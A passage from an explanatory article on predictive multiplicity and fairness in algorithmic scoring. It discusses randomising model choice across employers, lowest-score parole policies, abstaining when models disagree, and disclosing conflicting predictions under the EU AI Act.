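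Their argument is also about employers and lenders, who may largely choose their own criteria, while a public authority often may not. A school system that rates teachers by law, or a benefits office that pays people according to income, owes it to each person to apply the standard correctly, and a random error can deny someone what the standard grants. Sheri Lederman won her case partly because the state could not explain the swing in her score.

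An unreliable score is harder to defend as fair than a lottery. Creel and Hellman observe that people often regard lotteries as a model of fairness, but in an ordinary lottery everyone has the same odds and knows that chance decides. With an unreliable score, one applicant may be certain to pass while another has only an even chance and is told they are unsuitable if they fail. An employer who presents the score as a measure of suitability has arguably announced a criterion and then failed to apply it, which falls under Creel and Hellman's exception.

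### Sharing out the errors

If the harm comes from one system making the same mistake everywhere, greater consistency will not remove it. Creel and Hellman recommend adding randomness. A developer would keep a set of models that perform about equally well and pick one at random for each decision.

Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, and half of the available models would accept the applicant. If all ten employers use the same randomly chosen model, the applicant has a 50 percent chance of ten acceptances and a 50 percent chance of ten rejections. If each employer draws a model independently, the chance of ten rejections falls to 1 in 1,024. The expected number of acceptances is five in both cases, so randomising spreads the errors without reducing them.

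This remedy lowers test-retest reliability by design, since an applicant who applies twice to one employer may get two answers. An employer could avoid that by picking a model at random once and keeping it, as long as other employers pick their own. Neither version helps a qualified applicant whom every model rejects. Singh and Castillo add that the people affected often dislike randomisation.

They prefer to give each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Based on the error rates, for every 1,000 people released, this policy would wrongly rate about 108 fewer as likely to return to prison than a typical single model from the start of their search, but would rate as safe about 41 more who did return. Raising the cut-off on a single model might produce a similar trade-off. The policy would not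 transfer easily to hiring, where a generous score for one applicant can mean that another doesn't get the job.

Cooper and colleagues have the software make no prediction when self-consistency is too low. On one standard dataset, with a minimum self-consistency of 0.75, the error rate fell from 17 percent to 8 percent among the people who still received a prediction. It would have been close to 40 percent among the people who did not. But with random forests on the COMPAS data, almost half of all cases would have fallen below the minimum, and someone else would have had to decide them.

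Disclosure may be the easiest remedy where a person makes the final decision. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate performance for specific individuals as well as for whole datasets. It recommends that providers search for models of comparable accuracy and show conflicting predictions to the organisations that use the system. A prison official who learned that 40 models rated a prisoner high risk and 38 did not would know to look for other evidence before refusing parole.
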